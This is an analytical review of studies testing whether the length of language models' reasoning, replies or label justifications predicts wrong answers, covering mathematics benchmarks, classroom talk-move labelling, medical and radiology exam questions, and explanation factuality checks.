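Reasoning models had no advantage on MATH-500. They averaged 0.872, against 0.878 for the others, and a model without reasoning training had the highest value. The models without reasoning training averaged between about 800 and 1,700 tokens per problem, far more than an answer alone needs, so they evidently worked through the problems before answering.

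Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which response length varies little. On mathematics problems with open answers, length varies widely and correlates with difficulty. Althoubi's AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open mathematics problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

This shows that length can be a strong signal in mathematics without reasoning training. Such training could still make length more informative on multiple-choice questions, which is closer to what Devic and colleagues tested. The multiple-choice range is more relevant to labelling, and its lower end is barely better than chance.

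Guessing is one reason why errors are harder to detect when the options are fixed. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so no signal taken from the model's output can separate them. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Althoubi derives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

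The first term is the share of right answers that come from knowledge, which a perfect signal could rank correctly every time. The second covers lucky guesses, which it would rank correctly half the time. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. That gives $K = 0.181$, so more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the highest possible AUROC is 0.735.

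### Using length on new tasks and models

Length's losses between MATH-500 and the other benchmarks ranged from 0.079 to 0.220. Althoubi calls it the least portable of the signals in the study. Some of the loss probably comes from guessing, since two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Agreement among a model's eight answers to a question also became a less accurate signal in seven of the eight models, but length lost the most, or within 0.003 of the most, in all eight.

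AUROC also makes length look easier to apply across benchmarks and models than it is, because it depends only on how responses rank by length, while using length in practice requires a cut-off. Qwen3-8B's responses were three times as long on average on the AIME as on MATH-500. A cut-off of 10,000 tokens that picks out its unusually long responses on MATH-500 would probably flag most of its responses on the AIME, even though 72% of its answers there are right. The same cut-off would flag almost no responses from Gemma-3-27B, which averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500.

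Length still does well for a signal that needs no extra computation. Braun and colleagues tested three newer reasoning models on four benchmarks, leaving out unfinished responses. The median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, though the two groups overlapped substantially. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.711 for their own method, which uses the model's internal activations, and 0.696 for a method that runs the model five times.

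Some other signals of correctness partly reflect length. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the five-run method's AUROC fell by 0.094 and their own method's fell by 0.018. Althoubi found a more extreme case with hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which longer responses have more room for. Counting these words gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but 0.474 after a correction for length.

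A signal that ranks answers fairly well may still fail to improve the choice among them. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to spot failed responses when combining several answers to one question. Althoubi tested a related idea, a vote among eight answers that gave more weight to those that looked more reliable by length or another signal. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighting almost never changed which answer won.

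Length can also mislead when the error comes from the information a model receives. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 factual questions, each with a passage of text. When the passage contained false information, the model repeated the false answer 78% of the time, and its responses averaged 219 tokens, about the same as the 199 tokens with a correct passage. When the passage was irrelevant, responses averaged 1,311 tokens, and in 94% of them the model declined to answer, which was reasonable. Treating longer responses as more likely to be wrong would have meant accepting most of the false answers and flagging the reasonable refusals.

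### What seven wrong answers can support

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-R1 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It got 93 right. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters for right answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. The researchers propose 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence in an answer.

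The difference is in the same direction as in the larger studies, but the average length of wrong answers comes from just seven responses. If six of them had been as long as the average right one, a single response of about 35,000 characters would have produced the entire gap, and DeepSeek-R1 can write much longer responses than that.

The threshold is even less certain. If it caught six of the seven errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors it would catch in general would run from about 42% to over 99%. Moëll and colleagues also derived the threshold from the same 100 answers, so they had no new ones to test it on.

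Mathematics benchmarks can be too small as well. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on such small sets could vary greatly from run to run. Collecting 50 responses per problem, as the DeepSeek-R1 researchers did, gives a much more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on each problem, but the sample is still only 30 problems.

### From chains of thought to justifications

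A chain of thought grows long when a model that is still looking for an answer tries several methods, goes back to an earlier step or repeats a failed check. Each attempt can add hundreds of tokens. These steps are mostly missing from a justification because the model has already given its label. If the prompt asks for one or two sentences, there is also little room for length to vary, and 30-word justifications can't produce a gap of 5,500 tokens between right and wrong answers.

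Length could still be useful there, because even a difference of three or four words could separate right labels from wrong ones if it were consistent enough. But small differences can easily come from other sources, such as the name of the category or the number of details in the item.

A developer who can see how many hidden reasoning tokens a model uses could test whether it uses more of them when its label is wrong, even if the visible justifications are all about the same length.

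## The classroom labelling study of justification length

Ahtisham and colleagues compared the justifications of right and wrong labels. Four language models looked for six teaching techniques in transcripts of mathematics lessons and explained each one they found. Right labels tended to have shorter justifications than wrong ones for most of the techniques, but longer ones for one technique. The published results show that the lengths differ but not by how much, so it is unclear whether length would help anyone find wrong labels.

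### The six teaching moves

*The TalkMoves Dataset* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) contains 567 transcripts of school mathematics lessons. Two trained coders labelled each sentence a teacher spoke with one of six *talk moves* or with none. Talk moves are ways of getting students to share their thinking and respond to each other.

| Move | What the teacher does | Example | Share of teachers' utterances |
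|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Everyone Together | Gets students to listen and attend to each other | "What did Eliza just say her equation was?" | 13.1% |
| Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas | Invites students to respond to another student's idea | "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?" | 1.6% |
| Restating | Repeats a student's words exactly | "Add two here." | 1.5% |
| Revoicing | Repeats a student's point with additions or new wording | "Julia told us she would add two here." | 2.3% |
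| Pressing for Accuracy | Asks for a mathematical contribution or term | "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?" | 13.2% |
| Pressing for Reasoning | Asks students to explain, give evidence or connect ideas | "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" | 1.2% |
| None | | | 67.2% |

Some of these distinctions are subtle, and a single changed word can turn Restating into Revoicing. The coders still agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.91 for every move. Mistakes in the expert labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of what follows.

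### Collecting the justifications

Ahtisham and colleagues used 63 of the transcripts. They drew 800 utterances at random, keeping the moves in the same proportions as in the full dataset, and added the surrounding dialogue to give the models context. This brought the number of teacher utterances to 10,522.

GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet received definitions of the moves but no worked examples. The prompt asked for "a concise explanation" only when a move was present. The models produced 30,817 labels, all but 518 of them with an explanation. A label counted as right if it matched the experts' label.

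The paper quotes one of Gemini's justifications for a right label and one for a wrong label. The first reads, "The teacher explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning ('why') for their answer." In the second, the teacher "rephrases the student's question" to clarify that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating".

The justification for the wrong label is longer, at 23 words compared with 14. But the two justifications seem to be for different moves, Revoicing and Pressing for Reasoning, and much of the extra length comes from repeating what the student said about the floating object.

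### Shorter justifications for most right labels

Ahtisham and colleagues plotted the lengths separately for each move. Right labels had shorter justifications than wrong ones for most moves, including Pressing for Reasoning and Keeping Everyone Together. The exception was Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, where right labels had longer justifications, with a median of about 22 words. The paper gives no other length as a number.

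It is not quite clear whether the pattern held for all five of the other moves. According to the figure's caption, every difference was statistically significant, but the main text describes the one it reports as the only significant exception, so there may have been other exceptions that were not significant.

Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the general pattern as a sign of weak evidence. They suggest that when a label is right, the model can point to what the teacher did and stop, but when it is wrong, the model tends to "waffle", or use filler to defend a poor match.

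They attribute the exception to the number of people involved. To justify a correct label for this move, the model has to describe the teacher, the student who had the idea and the student who should react to it. If the label is wrong, there may be no such exchange to describe, so the explanation would be shorter and vaguer.

These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them. A test would need to count the filler in each justification, or the people it mentions. The words "classmate" and "peer" were typical of right labels for that move, which gives some indirect support to the explanation of the exception. However, in the paper's own pair of examples, the right one is shorter. It has 10 words and says the teacher asks students to react to a named student's idea. The wrong one has 12 and says students should connect their answer to the previous problem. One pair cannot settle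 the matter, but it shows that a justification can mention three people in few words.

The extra words in a wrong justification can also help a reader spot the error. One wrong Restating label came with the explanation that the teacher had repeated something "for clarification, changing the words". Restating means repeating a student's words exactly, so the phrase "changing the words" shows that the label is wrong.

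### How small the difference could be

With this much data, even a tiny difference can give a p-value below 0.05. If a move has 5,000 justifications, half of them for right labels, the standard rank test would reach p = 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.516, where 0.5 is chance. The exception had 1,918 justifications according to the main text, so with the same even split it would reach p = 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.526.

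The real differences may be much larger. Ahtisham and colleagues report no effect size, such as Cliff's delta, and did not test how well errors can be detected from length alone.

The p-values may also be too low. The abstract describes the data as 30,300 teacher utterances, but only 10,522 are distinct, so each appears almost three times on average. A confusing remark could lead several models to make the same mistake and justify it at length. An ordinary significance test would count those mistakes as independent evidence, and the paper mentions no correction for this.

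Some models may even have labelled the same utterance more than once. If each of the four had labelled every utterance once, 30,817 labels would mean that they found a move 73% of the time. That is surprisingly often, given the results of *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025), a companion paper by two members of the same team. They tested six models, including these four, on a sample with the same number of transcripts and teacher utterances. The table gives the range across the four models when the prompt contained no examples. Precision is the share of a model's labels for a move that were right, and recall is the share of the experts' labels for that move that the model also gave.

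| Move | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Everyone Together | 0.26–0.38 | 0.08–0.25 |
| Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas | 0.49–0.58 | 0.49–0.67 |
| Restating | 0.42–0.63 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Revoicing | 0.25–0.32 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Pressing for Accuracy | 0.58–0.65 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Pressing for Reasoning | 0.15–0.17 | 0.93–0.98 |

If moves were as common in the sample as in the full dataset, these figures imply that the models found one about 31% of the time. Ahtisham and colleagues mention "different generation attempts", so repeated runs might explain the excess. The two teams also used different prompts, and asking for explanations may have made the models more likely to find a move.

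### Combining four models

The paper gives justification lengths by move but not by model, so a difference between models could look like a difference between right and wrong labels. For the restating move, in Vanacore and Kizilcec's results, 63% of GPT-5's labels were right, compared with 42% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Suppose each model gives 100 such labels and, to use invented lengths, GPT-5 always writes 15 words and Claude always writes 25. Justifications for right labels would then be shorter on average, even though neither model writes less when it is right.

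The justifications would then average 19.0 words for the 105 right labels and 21.1 words for the 95 wrong ones, even though neither model writes more when it is wrong. Length would indicate only which model produced the label, which anyone running the models already knows.

Because of this exception, someone who flagged the longest justifications for every move would tend to flag the right labels for Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas. To use length on a new set of categories, they would first need enough expert-checked labels in each category to see whether the right or wrong labels have longer justifications. Ahtisham and colleagues tested only mathematics lessons and one prompt, and they caution that a different prompt or a limit on explanation length might change how errors show up in the text.

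### Hedging, insight and causal words

Ahtisham and colleagues also counted four kinds of words in the justifications, using the standard program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. They report that justifications for wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use "insight" words, such as "think" and "realize". Causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", were more common in justifications for right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. The rate of contrast words, such as "but" and "however", did not differ significantly (1.63 per 100 words for right labels and 1.74 for wrong ones).

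The causal words are too rare to show whether an individual label is right. If a typical justification has 20 words, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words is about one causal word in every 28 justifications, and 0.12 is about one in every 42. At either rate, nearly all justifications would contain none, whether the label was right or wrong.

Counting words such as "might" also doesn't show whose uncertainty they express. In Gemini's wrong justification, "might not be" belongs to the idea about the floating object that the teacher was rephrasing. Ahtisham and colleagues present the phrase as a sign of the model's own doubt, but Gemini expressed no doubt about its label. The same sentence of the justification also contains "because", which they associate with right labels.

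These counts combine all six moves, which could itself create differences between right and wrong justifications. An explanation of a Pressing for Reasoning label will naturally mention students' thinking. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's test, about five in six labels for that move were wrong, while most labels for Pressing for Accuracy were right. Words about thinking could therefore be more common in wrong justifications overall, even if they were equally common in right and wrong justifications for each move. The length comparison avoids this problem because it is made separately for each move.

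### The error detector

The study's best-known result is probably an error detector with an F1 score of 0.83. Ahtisham and colleagues trained it to predict whether a label was right from the words of the justification alone, without the lesson transcript. They turned each justification into a list of word weights, giving a word a high weight if it appeared often in that justification and rarely in the others. A random forest worked best of the five methods they tried. It combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on those weights.

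They trained the detector on 24,190 justifications and tested it on the remaining 6,110. All utterances from the same transcript went into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the detector might have been tested on one model's explanation of a remark after training on another model's explanation of the same remark. In a February 2026 preprint, Ahtisham and colleagues reported the same scores but did not mention this precaution.

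The detector's F1 of 0.83 combines its precision of 0.807 and recall of 0.854. Together with the accuracy of 81.1%, these figures imply that about 54% of the test labels belonged to the group the detector was meant to find. Putting every label in that group would have given an F1 of 0.70, so 0.83 is less impressive than it may seem.

The paper uses recall inconsistently. In the abstract, it means the share of wrong labels the detector found, but in the results section, it means the share of right labels the detector kept. The difference matters little in practice. The detector caught 85% of the errors on one reading and 76% on the other, and on both, a little over 80% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Since 46% to 54% of all the labels were wrong, a person would find errors faster by checking the flagged labels than by checking labels at random.

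That success is weak evidence about length, because length was not one of the detector's inputs. A longer justification usually contains more distinct words, so the detector may have picked up some information about length indirectly. But the words it relied on were often specific to the move. For Restating, "verbatim" and "repeats" were signs of a right label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" were signs of a wrong one. These words relate directly to how Restating is defined, regardless of how long the explanation is.

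The detector's F1 was above 0.85 for o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's wrong justifications read more like its right ones, and that errors may become harder to detect as models write more fluently. However, F1 also depends on how many of a model's labels are right, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Detectors trained separately for each move performed unevenly. According to the main text, F1 was 0.86 for Pressing for Accuracy, 0.78 for Restating and 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning. For Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, F1 rose from 0.15 with the general detector to 0.46 with a separate one.

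Even a score of 0.46 may be poor. About half of the labels for that move were right in Vanacore and Kizilcec's test. If the same was true here, calling every label right would have scored between 0.66 and 0.73. So the move with the unusual length pattern may also be one where the wording of a justification gives little help in judging whether the label is right.

Some numbers for individual moves differ between a figure caption and the main text. For Pressing for Accuracy, the caption gives an F1 of about 0.93 and the main text gives 0.86. For Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, the caption gives 350 labels and the main text gives 1,918. The 0.93 might belong to the general detector, in which case the separate detector did worse on that move. The 350 might be the number of labels in the test set, since a fifth of 1,918 is 384, but the paper does not confirm either explanation.

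### Moves the models missed

The models explained a label only when they found a move, so the data include explanations for false positives but not for "none" labels. The study therefore can't measure justification length when a model misses a move completely.

This is a serious gap for Keeping Everyone Together, one of the two most common moves. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's test, the four models missed between 75% and 92% of the cases that the experts had marked. The models may have given some of these a different move's label, along with a justification. The rest would have no justification, so neither length nor a word-based detector could identify them. For Pressing for Reasoning, by contrast, the models found nearly every case but also applied the label to many utterances where it did not belong. A check on justifications could catch that kind of error.

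A school using these labels to give teachers feedback would need to know about both false positives and false negatives. Removing false positives would make the remaining labels more reliable, but a teacher who often used Keeping Everyone Together could still appear to use it rarely if many of those uses were missed.

### Whether the explanation followed the label

Ahtisham and colleagues describe the explanations as justifications of a label the model has already produced, but they do not print the full prompt or the order of the output fields, so it is hard to be certain that the label came first. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's prompt, the model returns a list with one record per utterance, in which the label is the last field and there is no field for reasoning.

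A "Reasoning" field would produce a justification if it came at the end of each record, and a short chain of thought if it came before the label. The instruction to explain only when a move is present fits the end position better, because the model has to determine whether there is a move before it writes or omits an explanation.

Even then, a justification could affect later labels in the same block. The models received the transcripts in blocks of up to 20 utterances. If they returned a list like Vanacore and Kizilcec's, each model would have labelled and explained one utterance before it labelled the next. A mistaken explanation of one utterance might then lead the model to repeat the mistake on similar ones.

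Hidden reasoning also complicates the comparison, because the justifications may differ in how much of it came before them. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reason before their visible output, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet does so if a developer turns the feature on. The paper does not give the settings or the number of hidden reasoning tokens. Plotting the existing data separately for each model would show whether the length difference appears in all four.

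## Other comparisons of right and wrong answers by length

Medical researchers have also compared the length of right and wrong answers, usually by giving chatbots exam questions and measuring the replies. They tend to measure the whole reply, including the chosen option, the explanation and any discussion before the choice. Many papers don't report whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so readers can't tell whether the measured text was a chain of thought or a justification.

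In 2023, ChatGPT sometimes chose an option before explaining it and sometimes afterwards. In April, Huang, Lu and colleagues gave it a family medicine test from the University of Toronto (*Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance*, 2023). The sample replies they print start with the chosen option and then explain it. Two months later, Taloni, Borselli and colleagues gave it questions from an ophthalmology self-assessment test (*Comparative performance of humans versus GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5*, 2023). Almost every reply discussed the topic first and then chose an option. So we can't tell whether a study measured justifications just from knowing that it gave ChatGPT multiple-choice questions.

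### Exam answers from ChatGPT

Taloni and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 1,023 questions. GPT-4 got 82.4% right, and its correct answers averaged 156 words and its wrong answers 176. GPT-3.5 got 65.9% right, with averages of 202 words for correct answers and 213 for wrong ones. Both differences in length were statistically significant, but lengths varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 54 to 78 words.

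The paper gives no AUROC, but its means and standard deviations are enough for a rough calculation. If the lengths of right and wrong replies follow normal distributions with means $m_R$ and $m_W$ and standard deviations $s_R$ and $s_W$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_W - m_R}{\sqrt{s_R^2 + s_W^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for GPT-3.5. Real lengths are seldom exactly normal, so the second decimal means little.

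Under the same assumption, flagging every GPT-4 reply longer than 206 words would have selected about 205 replies, 56 of them wrong. A random 205 replies would contain about 36 wrong ones, so the method finds more errors than chance, but it misses 124 of the 180 wrong replies.

Because the discussion usually came before the choice, these figures are evidence about explanation-first answers. Taloni and colleagues write that word count has no effect on whether the model selects the right option, but that would be true only of a justification written after the choice. They noticed that overly long replies were often evasive and generic, but did not count them. Longer questions tended to get longer replies from both models, and the comparison of right and wrong replies does not adjust for this.

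In *Performance of Novel GPT-4 in Otolaryngology Knowledge Assessment*, Revercomb, Patel and colleagues (2024) put 150 ear, nose and throat questions to standard GPT-4 and to a customised version, whose instructions were to specialise in such questions, choose exactly one answer, give evidence-based explanations and check answers on the internet. They adjusted for question length, subject, difficulty and the share of trainees who got the question right.

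Standard GPT-4 averaged 1,204 characters when right and 1,565 when wrong, a larger gap than in ophthalmology. The paper gives only an overall standard deviation, from which we can estimate an AUROC of about 0.68 if right and wrong answers vary equally in length. On the same questions, the customised version averaged 1,460 characters when right and 1,449 when wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.49.

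Some of the length gap for standard GPT-4 may come from replies that didn't give a single answer, since a reply that discusses several options without choosing one may well be long. Standard GPT-4 chose several options or none on 13 questions (8.7%), while the customised version always chose one. If all 13 counted as wrong, they would make up nearly a third of standard GPT-4's 42 wrong replies.

After the adjustment, reply length was not associated with a right answer. The only factors that remained associated were use of the customised version and a question about plastic and reconstructive surgery. This is weaker evidence against a link with length than it seems, because the analysis combined both versions, and length had differed between right and wrong replies in only one of them. There were also few wrong replies, 42 from one version and 28 from the other. Revercomb and colleagues do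 not state whether the explanations came before or after the answers.

Huang and colleagues compared length only between models, although their sample replies make their study look like the better test of justifications. GPT-4 got 89 of 108 questions right and averaged 787 characters per reply, while GPT-3.5 got 62 right and averaged 1,011. These figures illustrate the risk of combining models, as in the classroom study. Even if every reply were exactly as long as its model's average, the combined wrong replies would average 946 characters and the right ones 879.

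Longer explanations were not necessarily fuller. GPT-4's replies were shorter on average than GPT-3.5's, but 86.1% of them explained why it had rejected the other options, against 16.7% for GPT-3.5. In the printed example, a man has a knife wound through his cheek and the right answer is oral antibiotics. GPT-3.5 chose an alcohol mouthwash and justified it in 127 words. GPT-4 chose antibiotics and used about 140 words because it also discussed the three other options.

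### Thirty-four models on radiology questions

The largest medical comparison found almost no difference in length between right and wrong answers. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, without images, to 34 models, ranging from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

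Each model answered every question twice. The first time it saw only the question and the options. The second time it also received a report on the evidence for and against each option, which another model had written from articles on the radiology website Radiopaedia. All 34 models received the same report. Together they gave 5,746 replies in each condition.

The table gives median lengths in tokens. A positive delta means that right replies tended to be longer than wrong ones.

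| Questions | Evidence report | Right replies | Wrong replies | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 169 | No | 280 | 256 | 0.04 |
| All 169 | Yes | 660 | 668 | −0.004 |
| 104 based on cases | No | 282 | 259 | 0.02 |
| 104 based on cases | Yes | 702 | 689 | 0.04 |
| 65 in the style of a board exam | No | 279 | 250.5 | 0.11 |
| 65 in the style of a board exam | Yes | 596 | 593 | 0.03 |

Without the report, right replies were slightly longer than wrong ones, the opposite of the result in ophthalmology. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.020) but too small to be of practical use. A delta of 0.04 means that a wrong reply is longer than a right one about 48% of the time. The medians differed by only 24 tokens, while the middle half of the right replies spanned 334 tokens. With the report, the lengths of right and wrong replies did not differ significantly (p = 0.833).

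The first condition had 1,477 wrong replies, so a difference as large as GPT-4's in ophthalmology would have been obvious, and a shortage of data cannot explain this result. But many replies concerned the same item, as in the classroom study, so the p-value of 0.020 is probably too low.

In the methods section, the researchers define one length for the part of a reply that contains the reasoning and another for the final answer or summary, but in the results they report only the total number of tokens in each reply. A chain of thought, a one-line answer and a justification would therefore all count towards that total, and none of the differences in the table applies to justifications alone.

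The prompts do not establish whether the models explained before or after answering. The supplement gives only the opening words of the prompt, which match one printed in full in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), the study that introduced the evidence reports. That prompt tells the model to read the question carefully and choose the best option. It does not ask for an explanation, so each model could explain before the answer, after it or not at all. When a reply judged to be wrong named several options, Farajiamiri and colleagues took the last one as the model's choice. This suits replies that reason first, but could record the wrong choice when a reply answers first and then discusses the alternatives.

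Longer replies may also have had an advantage in the grading. Part of the grading used a language model to check whether each reply contained the correct answer, and a reply that discusses every option is more likely to contain it. Manual checks of 100 replies found no grading mistakes, so a large distortion is unlikely, although an error rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with that result.

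Combining 34 models could hide a link between length and correctness within each model. Without the evidence report, accuracy ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 88% for DeepSeek-R1. If the more accurate models also wrote more, that would tend to make right replies longer in the combined data, which could cancel out a tendency for each model to write more when it was wrong. The near-zero delta shows that length is useless for telling right replies from wrong ones when many models are mixed together. The paper gives no lengths for individual models, so it leaves open whether length would help with replies from just one.

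With the evidence report, right replies tended to be slightly longer than wrong ones in both sets of questions, but the delta for all questions combined was just below zero. Replies to the case-based questions were longer (right replies had a median of 702 tokens, against 596 in the other set) and were wrong nearly twice as often (23% against 12%). Combining the sets therefore added many long, wrong replies, which cancelled the small differences within each set.

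With the report, the typical reply was more than twice as long, and overall accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. But within each condition, right and wrong replies hardly differed in length, so the extra accuracy probably came from the evidence rather than the additional words.

Agreement between the models was far more informative than length. On the 104 case-based questions without the report, a median of 85% of models chose the most popular option when it was right, compared with 58% when it was wrong. Delta was 0.71, although this compares whole questions and only 12 had a wrong majority. But on one question, 94% of the models chose the same wrong option.

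The journal version, *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (2026), gives the same overall length results and calls the comparison exploratory.

### Free-text answers and different versions of a model

Some medical studies ask open questions, so the answers have no label for an explanation to come before or after. Experts rate each answer, and the researchers test whether longer answers get higher or lower ratings. They usually report Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

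In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) had six urologists score four models' answers to 59 questions. The correlation between length and score was 0.18 (p = 0.12). A correlation of that size across all 236 answers would have given a p-value of about 0.006, so the calculation must have used fewer answers, but the paper does not specify which ones.

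The scoring scale makes even this weak correlation hard to interpret. Answers lost points for missing details and earned the top score for being comprehensive, so a brief but correct answer could score badly. The model with the shortest answers, o3-mini, had the lowest scores. Yan and colleagues attribute this largely to details it left out.

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports separate ratings for accuracy and quality, which avoids some of this problem. Across answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the correlation between word count and accuracy was 0.02. Longer answers got slightly lower ratings for quality (−0.24) and even for completeness (−0.22). Among Claude's answers alone, the correlation with quality was −0.43. Length may therefore be related to how experts rate an answer's quality but not to its accuracy.

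In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, two versions of a medical model both scored 41.67%, although one typically wrote 2,435 tokens per explanation and the other 3,700. The equal scores are a reason not to choose a model for its long explanations, but they don't show whether either version wrote more when it was wrong.

### Checking the content of an explanation

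In an earlier study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) looked for errors in the content of explanations but did not compare their lengths. They tested explanations written before the answer and after it, which makes the study especially relevant to justifications.

They used three tasks with 250 test items each: artificial puzzles about who knows whom, questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The prompts contained example items with explanations either before or after the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the four models, InstructGPT and its successor text-davinci-002, both from OpenAI.

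| Model | Task | No explanation | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Puzzles | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT | Two-paragraph questions | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| InstructGPT | Sentence pairs | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Puzzles | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Two-paragraph questions | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Sentence pairs | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

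Explaining first raised accuracy in five of the six cases and lowered it sharply in the other. Answering first also raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on the puzzles by nine points, a gain that must have come from the explained examples in the prompt.

Ye and Durrett then checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning that the text given to the model supported it. A program could check this exactly for the puzzles, because every explanation followed the same pattern, as in "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." An explanation was factual if both halves matched sentences in the puzzle.

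When InstructGPT answered puzzles before explaining, 89.6% of its outputs had either a right answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a nonfactual one, compared with 66.5% when it explained first. The other three models also produced these pairings more often when they answered first. For text-davinci-002, the figures were 95.8% when it answered first and 91.2% when it explained first.

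A likely reason is that InstructGPT's justifications nearly always supported the chosen answer (95.2%). If that answer was wrong, no true facts in the puzzle supported it, so the model had to invent some. When it explained before answering, it could state two true facts that did not answer the question and then give a wrong answer.

Length could hardly have shown which answers to these puzzles were right, because every explanation had the same form and almost the same number of words. Right and wrong explanations can also be the same length for more natural questions. When asked how many chapters a manga had, InstructGPT wrote in its explanation that the manga "has 64 chapters". The correct number in the passage was 24, and an explanation giving that number would have been exactly as long.

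The researchers also used fact checks to correct some answers. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each puzzle and kept the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other tasks had no exact check, so Ye and Durrett used word overlap. For the sentence pairs, the score was the share of words in the explanation $E$ that also appeared in the first sentence, $P$:

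$$V(E) = \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}.$$

Dividing the score by the explanation's length prevents a long explanation from scoring well merely because it has more words. Ye and Durrett combined this score with the model's probabilities for the three labels, using 128 labelled items to set the weights. When the model answered before explaining, this raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. Using only the probabilities raised it to 65.4%.

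So most of the gain came from the probabilities, and word overlap added about three points. The researchers call overlap a weak signal. As the manga example shows, a false statement can consist almost entirely of words from the passage. The models are also several generations old, and text-davinci-002's justifications for the puzzles were already factual 83.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for InstructGPT's.

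### Where the results clash

The table below gives each comparison of right and wrong answers as an AUROC, where a value above 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to be longer. Values marked "about" are calculated from published means and standard deviations, and the radiology values are converted from Cliff's delta.

| Study | Order | What the researchers counted | Which were longer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
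| Taloni and colleagues, GPT-4 | Explanation usually first | Words in the whole reply | Wrong | About 0.60 |
| Taloni and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Explanation usually first | Words in the whole reply | Wrong | About 0.54 |
| Revercomb and colleagues, standard GPT-4 | Not stated | Characters in the whole reply | Wrong | About 0.68 |
| Revercomb and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | Not stated | Characters in the whole reply | Neither | About 0.49 |
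| Farajiamiri and colleagues, question only | Left to each model | Tokens in the whole reply | Right, very slightly | 0.48 |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues, with evidence | Left to each model | Tokens in the whole reply | Neither | 0.50 |
| Ahtisham and colleagues | Probably answer first | Length of the justification | Wrong for most teaching moves, right for one | Not reported |

The clearest disagreement is between the ophthalmology and radiology studies. Both used multiple-choice medical questions and measured the length of whole replies, but wrong replies were longer in one and very slightly shorter in the other. The ophthalmology study analysed each model separately, whereas the radiology study pooled 34 models. Lengths for each radiology model would show whether pooling explains the disagreement.

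The two versions of GPT-4 tested in otolaryngology gave conflicting results, even though they answered the same questions. Their instructions differed, and only one could check its answers online, so the link between length and errors may depend on the set-up as much as on the model. But there were so few wrong answers that part of the difference could be due to chance.

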